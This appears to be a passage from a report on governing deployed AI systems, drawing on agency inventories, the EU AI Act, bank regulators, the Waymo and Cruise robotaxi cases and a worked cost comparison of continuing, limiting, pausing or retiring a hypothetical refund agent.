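The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet a federal deadline for AI risk management. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its compliance for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopy results and breast exams. The department retired four other uses or moved them back to a stage before deployment, which exempted them from the requirements.

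The Department of Labor told FedScoop it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the standards, but its inventory lists only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The State Department reported it had decommissioned nothing, although one high-impact use that had been a pilot earlier in the year was now listed as retired.

The deadline may therefore have led agencies to stop some systems, but the published information can't show whether those systems were dangerous. An agency might also retire a rarely used tool because it isn't worth the paperwork. A completed inventory entry doesn't prove that a safeguard works, either. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that it was still developing monitoring procedures and hadn't completed an independent review.

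Five departments (Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security) had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. FedScoop describes it as one of the department's most controversial high-impact uses, but the public had no updated account of its safeguards. M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

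### Relabelling as an unlisted option

Two agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their AI uses. The Department of Energy had applied it to two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and dropped it from both in its April inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency also dropped it from an AI system for managing records. Uses that lose the label are exempt from the minimum practices, so an agency can keep running them as before.

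These changes may have been correct. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, and a cautious official may have labelled it too strictly at first. The Department of Energy didn't respond to FedScoop, so outsiders can't tell whether the department corrected a mistake or avoided work. Both changes appeared in inventories published around the deadline, which is a reason to ask.

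By contrast, FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One of the few, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a document search tool from independent review, although the inventory already listed it as not high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks waivers could become more common and suggests watching them. Label changes deserve at least as much attention, because they take less effort and exempt a use from more requirements.

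Relabelling is in effect a seventh decision. It leaves the system and its authority unchanged, as continuing does, but nobody has to show that the system deserves to continue. Organisations can be tempted to relabel even without a government rule. For example, three of the refund agent's 12 wrong payments were duplicate refunds. If the owner reclassified those as "accounting errors", nine wrong payments would remain in the sample of 600, and the measured rate would fall from 2% to the 1.5% tolerance. The retailer would still lose just as much money as before.

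A reviewer can test a new label by asking whether the system's use has changed. If it hasn't, the old label must have been wrong from the start, and the owner should be able to explain why. Someone other than the owner should approve the change, and the retailer should report its error rate under both definitions for the next few reviews. Readers could then see how much of an improvement came from the agent and how much from the new definition.

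### What the EU AI Act requires of suppliers and users

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a high-risk system and to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under *Article 20*, in the European Commission's text of July 27, 2026, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

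Two of these words have narrower meanings than usual. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definitions:

| Step | Meaning in the Act | Closest of the six decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bring into conformity | Make the system meet the Act's requirements | Change, or reduce autonomy if people have too little control |
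| Withdraw | Prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market | None for existing users, who can keep running it |
| Disable | Not defined separately | Pause or retire |
| Recall | Get the system returned to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use | Pause or retire |

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT was a withdrawal in everyday language, but it is closer to a recall in the Act's terms because people were already using the system. If a provider only withdraws a faulty system, as the Act defines it, every existing copy keeps running.

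The deployer has less choice under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text. It must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

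Suppose an employer notices that a hiring tool it bought seems to give older applicants lower scores. A reason to suspect a risk is enough for the employer to act, even without proof of discrimination. It suspends the tool and tells the provider, who must investigate the cause with the employer and report to the authorities. Once the provider warns its other customers, they may also have reason to suspect the risk and have to suspend the tool, which could stop its use across the EU within days.

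Article 26 makes stopping easy, but it sets no criteria for restarting a suspended system. The employer could wait for the provider's correction, but it would still need to test the corrected tool on its own applicants. The rule is stricter for police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect. In most cases they must ask a court or an independent authority for permission, beforehand or within 48 hours. A refusal settles the outcome, because the police must then stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that search.

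None of these duties apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties and the provider's record-keeping duties both start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other laws, including anti-discrimination laws, already apply to the employer.

The 2026 amendment that postponed these duties didn't change the wording of Article 20, but it may narrow where it applies. According to Osborne Clarke, the European Commission can now limit a provider's duties under Articles 17 to 25 for some products, if other product laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which products. Article 26 isn't in that range, so a hospital might still have to suspend use of a medical device under the AI Act even where another law governs how the manufacturer corrects it. Neither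 Article 20 nor Article 26 applies to certain other products, such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

### Banks in the United States and Singapore

The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, and a private retailer falls outside M-25-21. A bank that used a similar agent to settle disputed card payments would need to consider its financial regulator, but its obligations would depend heavily on the country.

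In the United States, the Federal Reserve suggests three responses when a bank's model no longer performs as expected. The bank can adjust the model, redevelop it, or apply an overlay, which is a correction that staff add to the model's output, such as raising every predicted loan loss by 10%. This report classes all three as changes. If a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, which may amount to reducing its autonomy.

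The guidance doesn't force any of these decisions. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank with a payment agent must use its general risk management to decide what controls the agent needs. It could still apply effective challenge, which isn't specific to older models.

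Six months later, on October 7, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, took a broader approach when it issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and, as Digital Policy Alert notes, to all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents.

| | United States | Singapore |
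|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | All financial institutions |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | Included |
| Responses suggested | Overlay, adjustment or redevelopment when a model no longer performs as expected | Limiting, suspending or replacing third-party AI whose risks are too high |
| Who decides on the response | The bank | The institution |

The three Singapore responses come from The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. An institution should consider them when it can't bring the risks of another company's AI within its risk appetite, which is close to what the retailer calls its tolerance. "Limiting" could mean reducing autonomy, which would give a bank an option between repairing the system and switching it off after an incident. But MAS only asks institutions to consider the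 responses, so a bank that considered them and carried on could still argue that it had followed the guidelines.

MAS also wants someone to be accountable before anything goes wrong. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, each institution should keep an inventory of its AI systems, their approved uses and the people responsible for them. The institution should consider how much autonomy a system has when assessing its risk. Basic rules, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings.

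During the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, asked for lighter requirements. It wanted new governance structures only where absolutely necessary, and MAS has since confirmed that institutions can use their existing structures and don't need a special AI committee. ASIFMA also wanted the rules on third parties to focus more on AI that institutions buy directly than on AI that contractors use while providing other services, but MAS kept the rule broad. Institutions remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it, so a bank is accountable if a contractor's chatbot gives its customers wrong information.

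Institutions have until October 7, 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management, and another year to meet those on controls and staff skills. MAS plans to consult them in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. In a November 2026 speech reported in The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, argued that agents with more discretion and more consequential actions need stronger assurance and controls. MAS is developing a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank identify whom an agent represents and what the agent is authorized to do. Chia also asked who should be responsible when an agent makes a wrong payment or exceeds its instructions, but did not answer the question.

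## How does reducing autonomy differ from pausing or retiring, and how should a review choose?

Official rules seldom make the whole decision. If a system does useful work but also causes harm, the review often has to choose between reducing its autonomy, pausing it and retiring it. Each option limits the harm, but they leave the organisation with different risks, workloads and evidence. For the refund agent, with staff taking over whatever it no longer does, they compare like this:

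| | Reduce autonomy | Pause | Retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure that remains | 16,000 refunds a month without approval, and the errors clerks miss in the other 4,000 | Mistakes by the staff who take over | Mistakes by staff, and any access that nobody revoked |
| Who does the work | The agent, with clerks approving larger refunds | Staff, for all 20,000 requests | Staff, permanently |
| New evidence about the agent | Its proposals on all 20,000 requests | Replays and tests | None |
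| How it returns | A manager lifts the limit | It meets the restart criteria | The retailer launches it again from the start |

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks and cloud services, defines a level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to look things up, the tools it may use to change things, and the checks it can't bypass. A review can use this definition to tell the decisions apart more exactly. Reducing an agent's autonomy means removing some of its tools for changing things or adding checks, while pausing or retiring it means removing all its tools.

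In a survey of 185 sources, Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and help diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that make changes themselves. Reducing an agent's autonomy therefore returns it to the kind of work that researchers have tested best.

Reducing autonomy helps only if people can catch the system's errors in time. A clerk can hold a refund overnight, but nobody can approve a car's lane change in advance, so someone has to sit in the car, ready to take over within seconds. Two cases involving driverless taxis show how this affects the choice.

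### Waymo: off the freeways, still on city streets

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company also stopped selling freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. City rides continued. Waymo makes more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to a company figure in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

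Waymo's system as a whole seems to have had its autonomy reduced, because it still drives alone but on fewer roads. Its freeway rides, though, are paused. If Waymo had only reduced autonomy on freeways, it would still have carried passengers there, with a trained driver in each car. The California DMV's rules list requiring such a driver as one possible restriction, alongside limits on fleet size, hours, area and type of road. Waymo's freeway tests resemble reduced autonomy, since the software drives and a person supervises, but they aren't live use.

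The difference affects how much Waymo can learn. A supervised passenger service would meet roadworks wherever customers travelled, while a test fleet meets them only where the company sends it. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) limits the tests to places outside California, but Kelety and CBS News mention no such limit. If Engadget is right, Waymo will have to use evidence from other states to show that its cars can handle Californian roadworks.

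The fallback is also unusual because many passengers can still take a Waymo by a slower route through the city. Using city streets protects road crews on the freeway but adds miles among pedestrians and cyclists, so some of the risk shifts to them.

Waymo had already paused its freeway rides once, in May, after similar incidents, and it recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) describes a gradual return from July 29, starting in Phoenix, with customers joining a list for access. That was a sensible way to restart, yet the three cars drove into the construction zone just over three months later. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The DMV won't lift the ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency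 vehicles. Because one repair has already failed, the DMV has good reason to demand this evidence before any driverless car returns to the freeway.

### Cruise: from a smaller fleet to the end of the service

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), went through all three decisions in 16 months.

| Date | What happened | Decision | Work that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
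| August 18, 2023 | Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night | Reduce autonomy | Driverless rides with half the fleet |
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in California | Pause in one state | Tests with a safety driver, and driverless rides elsewhere |
| October 26, 2023 | Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city | Pause everywhere | Supervised driving |
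| Mid-November 2023 | Cruise also began pausing supervised and manual driving in the US | Wider pause | Closed-course driving and simulation |
| December 10, 2024 | GM stopped funding the robotaxi work | Retire | Development of driver assistance for personal cars |

The first step followed a collision with a fire engine in San Francisco that injured a Cruise passenger. Hull (2023) reported that officials had ordered the cut, but the DMV's statement in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision* describes it as a request, and Cruise agreed to it. According to Carscoops, the DMV reserved the right to suspend or revoke the company's permits after investigating.

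Halving Cruise's fleet reduced how much its cars drove without a person, but each remaining car had as much autonomy as before. The number of crashes should roughly halve, while the risk on each journey stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues suggest limits of this kind for harms that depend on scale, such as an AI model producing misinformation quickly, but one car is enough to cause a severe crash.

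On October 2, a pedestrian in San Francisco fell into the path of a Cruise car after another vehicle hit them, according to the California DMV's (2023) suspension order. Cruise (2023) later issued a recall because its software could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds for the suspension, including that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

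The finding of misrepresentation was a strong reason to prefer a pause, because a regulator who lets a system run under limits depends on the operator's reports to know whether the limits are working. Similarly, if the retailer finds gaps in the refund agent's logs, it can't tell whether reducing the agent's autonomy is containing the errors, so it should pause the agent until it can trust the logs again.

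The suspension didn't affect Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver, so the company could have kept gathering evidence on the road. KTVU's *Cruise says it's pausing driverless operations across all fleets* quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to earn public trust and was not responding to any new incident. Three weeks later, Cruise also stopped its supervised and manual driving, which involved about 70 vehicles, and again gave trust as a reason.

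Cruise probably lost less evidence this way than one might expect. It estimated that, before a software update, a similar collision that risked serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10 million miles takes 30 million miles without such a collision. The 70 vehicles would need almost 12 years to drive that far if each drove 100 miles a day. Engineers can learn much more about a fault this rare by staging the collision on a closed course or simulating it.

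GM (2024) said it ended the robotaxi work because of the time and money needed to expand it and because competition was growing. It expected the decision to cut spending by more than $1 billion a year. These reasons were commercial, so GM could retire the service without settling whether engineers could make the cars safe enough.

In 2023 the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, which may explain why it asked for the smaller fleet instead of imposing it. The California DMV (2025) then proposed temporary restrictions for incidents that don't require a full suspension, and these became part of its rules in April 2026. NIST's playbook has no entry for reducing autonomy, but California's rules now include several ways to do it for cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes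 a very limited pause, in which emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars and the operator must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

### The refund agent's monthly costs

The regulators' statements don't include costs for any of these options, but the retailer can estimate them. Suppose the refund agent makes 400 wrong payments a month, each costing $40 in lost money and $20 in staff time to fix. It also makes two serious errors a month at $20,000 each, and costs $10,000 a month to run. Continuing unchanged then costs $74,000 a month.

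If clerks approve the 4,000 refunds above $100, their time costs $12,000, or six minutes per refund at $30 an hour. Assume they catch 70% of the errors they see. The larger refunds include only 80 of the 400 wrong payments, but these are the most expensive ones and account for half the ordinary losses. They also include 90% of the serious errors. The monthly cost is therefore:

running cost + approval cost + ordinary losses × (1 − 0.5 × catch rate) + serious losses × (1 − 0.9 × catch rate)

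If the retailer pauses the agent, staff handle all 20,000 requests. Each request takes 12 minutes, including finding the records, deciding and writing to the customer, so the staff time costs $120,000. Assume that staff make ordinary mistakes costing $16,000 and no serious ones.

| Monthly cost | Continue | Approval above $100 | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
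| Staff | $0 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Ordinary errors | $24,000 | $15,600 | $16,000 |
| Serious errors | $40,000 | $14,800 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$74,000** | **$52,400** | **$136,000** |

Approval is the cheapest option, costing $21,600 a month less than continuing. Retiring the agent and leaving the work to staff would cost $136,000 a month, the same as pausing it, but pausing would give the retailer the chance to bring the agent back.

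The cost of a pause depends heavily on how quickly staff work. If they needed five minutes per request, as in the earlier estimate of $50,000 a month, the total would fall to $66,000, less than the cost of continuing but more than that of approval. A pause would be the cheapest option only if staff decided each request in about 3.6 minutes. The table also assumes that the retailer can stop paying the agent's running costs during a pause, which its contracts may not allow.

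### What would change the ranking

The number of serious errors matters most, and the retailer knows it least well.

| Serious errors a month | Continue | Approval above $100 | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $34,000 | $37,600 | $136,000 |
| 2 | $74,000 | $52,400 | $136,000 |
| 5 | $134,000 | $74,600 | $136,000 |
| 14 | $314,000 | $141,200 | $136,000 |

With approval, each serious error the agent makes adds $7,400 to the expected cost, because 37% of them still get through. Pausing becomes cheaper than approval when:

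$37,600 + $7,400 × serious errors > $136,000

This happens at about 13.3 serious errors a month, or one in 1,500 cases. The retailer's audit found no serious errors in 600 cases, which is too few to rule out a rate that high. By the rule of three, the audit would need about 4,500 cases without a serious error.

At ten minutes each, checking 4,500 payments would take 750 hours and cost $22,500. Pausing an agent that could have run with approval costs $83,600 a month more than necessary, so the audit would pay for itself if it avoided about eight days of needless pausing. The result could be inconclusive, though. If the agent makes two serious errors a month, there is about a 36% chance that a sample of that size would contain at least one. If it contained exactly one, the retailer would need a sample of about 7,100 cases to rule out the break-even rate.

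Evidence that approval is unnecessary would be much harder to get. Continuing is cheaper than approval only if the agent makes fewer than about one serious error every three and a half months. Showing that the error rate is this low would take around 210,000 clean cases, or more than ten months of payments. The retailer will probably never have that evidence, so any decision to remove approval will rest partly on other grounds, such as a server limit that blocks very large payments.

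If clerks catch only 30% of the errors they see, rather than the 70% assumed here, approval costs $71,600 a month, almost as much as continuing. Below 25%, approval costs more than continuing, because the clerks' time costs more than the errors they stop would have. Catch rates in the experiments on human review described earlier ranged from 12% to 44%, so 70% may be too high.

### Approving larger refunds or taking them away from the agent

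The retailer could instead pause the agent only for refunds above $100 and have staff decide those 4,000 cases from scratch. At 12 minutes each, these decisions would cost $24,000 instead of the $12,000 for approvals. Suppose half the cost of staff mistakes again comes from the larger refunds.

| | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Running the agent | $10,000 |
| Staff time on larger refunds | $24,000 |
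| Staff mistakes on larger refunds | $8,000 |
| The agent's ordinary errors on smaller refunds | $12,000 |
| The agent's serious errors on smaller refunds | $4,000 |
| **Total** | **$58,000** |

This partial pause costs $5,600 more than approval if clerks catch 70% of errors, but $13,600 less if they catch 30%. The two cost the same at a catch rate of about 58%, and every catch rate in those experiments was lower. The retailer should therefore take the larger refunds away from the agent if its clerks perform similarly.

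A small test may not show whether the clerks catch more than 58% of errors. If they caught 14 of 20 planted errors (70%), their true catch rate could still be below 58%, whereas catching 70 of 100 would be just enough to show that it is higher.

During a partial pause, the retailer can keep gathering evidence about large refunds by running the agent in shadow mode, as it would to test a change. Waymo's supervised freeway tests serve a similar purpose while its freeway rides are suspended.

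The comparison assumes that staff working alone make no serious errors. If fraudsters can deceive staff as easily as they deceive the agent, the partial pause is much less worthwhile.

### Repairing a paused agent or retiring it

Suppose fraudsters find a trick that pushes serious errors above the break-even rate, and the retailer pauses the whole agent. Engineers propose a repair that costs $300,000 and has a 60% chance of bringing serious errors back to two a month. If it works, the agent can return with approval, and the retailer saves $83,600 a month compared with leaving the work to staff. The expected gain is:

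0.6 × $83,600 × months of remaining use − $300,000

The repair breaks even if the agent has six months of use left and gains about $302,000 if it has 12. If only five months remain, perhaps because the supplier is about to withdraw the model, the repair loses about $49,000 and the retailer should retire the agent.

These figures leave out the time the repair takes. If it takes four of the 12 months, the agent has eight months to earn back the cost, and the gain falls to about $101,000. If it takes six months, the gain is almost zero.

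The 60% is also a guess. Over 12 months of use, the repair is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 30%, but over five months it would have to be above 72%. Engineers who have already failed to repair the same fault should usually lower their estimate, as Waymo's second freeway pause suggests.

A short investigation can change the answer. Suppose the first $50,000 of the work would show whether the rest will succeed. The retailer would then spend the other $250,000 only 60% of the time, so the expected cost falls to $200,000 and the break-even point falls to four months. With five months left, the repair's expected gain is now about $51,000. A pause is most valuable when a little time or money can resolve the main uncertainty.

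### What the calculation leaves out

Requiring approval delays thousands of honest customers, and if each delay cost the retailer more than $5.40 in complaints and lost business, approval would cost more than continuing. The monthly totals also count only the retailer's losses, not the customers'. Someone whom the agent wrongly refuses and labels a fraudster may lose little money but be very distressed, and the retailer may never hear about it.

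A manager who compares only average costs might also overlook the risk of a ruinous loss. Suppose a security flaw gives criminals a one in 1,000 chance each month of stealing $10 million through the agent. This adds only $10,000 to the expected monthly cost, less than the cost of the clerks' time, so the manager might leave the flaw open. But a loss that large could close the company, and the chance of suffering it over five years is about 6%.

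Money is an even poorer measure when people can die. The retailer can recover some wrong payments and compensate customers for others, but Waymo couldn't compensate a construction worker killed by one of its cars.

### The case for fixed limits

Under a fixed limit, staff act once a set threshold is reached, such as a certain number of serious errors, without first comparing the costs. The best argument for such limits is that an expected cost can be least reliable when the stakes are highest. After the clean audit of 600, there could be anywhere from 0 to 100 serious errors a month, so continuing might cost from $34,000 to more than $2 million a month. An owner who wants to keep the agent can pick a low figure from that range in good faith.

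Limits also protect people who bear the risk without sharing the benefit. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones, so a calculation based on losses so far would have favoured leaving its cars on the freeway. A better calculation would include the chance of killing a worker, but nobody can estimate that well from a few incidents. The DMV called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" and acted before anyone was hurt.

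The main objection to a limit is that it can ignore what replaces the system. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars are relatively safe and cause few significant injuries. If a ban moved passengers to more dangerous drivers, it could cause more injuries than it prevented. At the extreme, a limit of zero serious crashes would rule out human drivers as well as automated ones.

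California's rules deal with part of this objection by separating the decision to act from the choice of response. The California DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting, suspending or revoking a permit. It can act immediately on certain grounds, including an imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information or an open federal recall of the driving system, and can still choose the mildest response that deals with the problem. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The rules set no numerical threshold for an "imminent hazard", so officials still have to use their judgement.

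The retailer can use both methods by applying its fixed limits first and then comparing the costs of the options that remain. It can also use its cost estimates to set the limits in advance, when nobody is under pressure. For example, it might require a pause after the sixth serious error in a month, including any that clerks stop. An agent with a true rate of two serious errors a month would reach this limit by chance in about one month in 60. An agent at the break-even rate of 13 would reach it in 99% of months, usually within two weeks.

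These odds assume that the errors are unrelated, so two similar frauds in one week would justify an earlier pause. For irreversible harm, waiting for a sixth case would be indefensible, and the limit should apply to near misses, as it did when California barred Waymo from the freeways.
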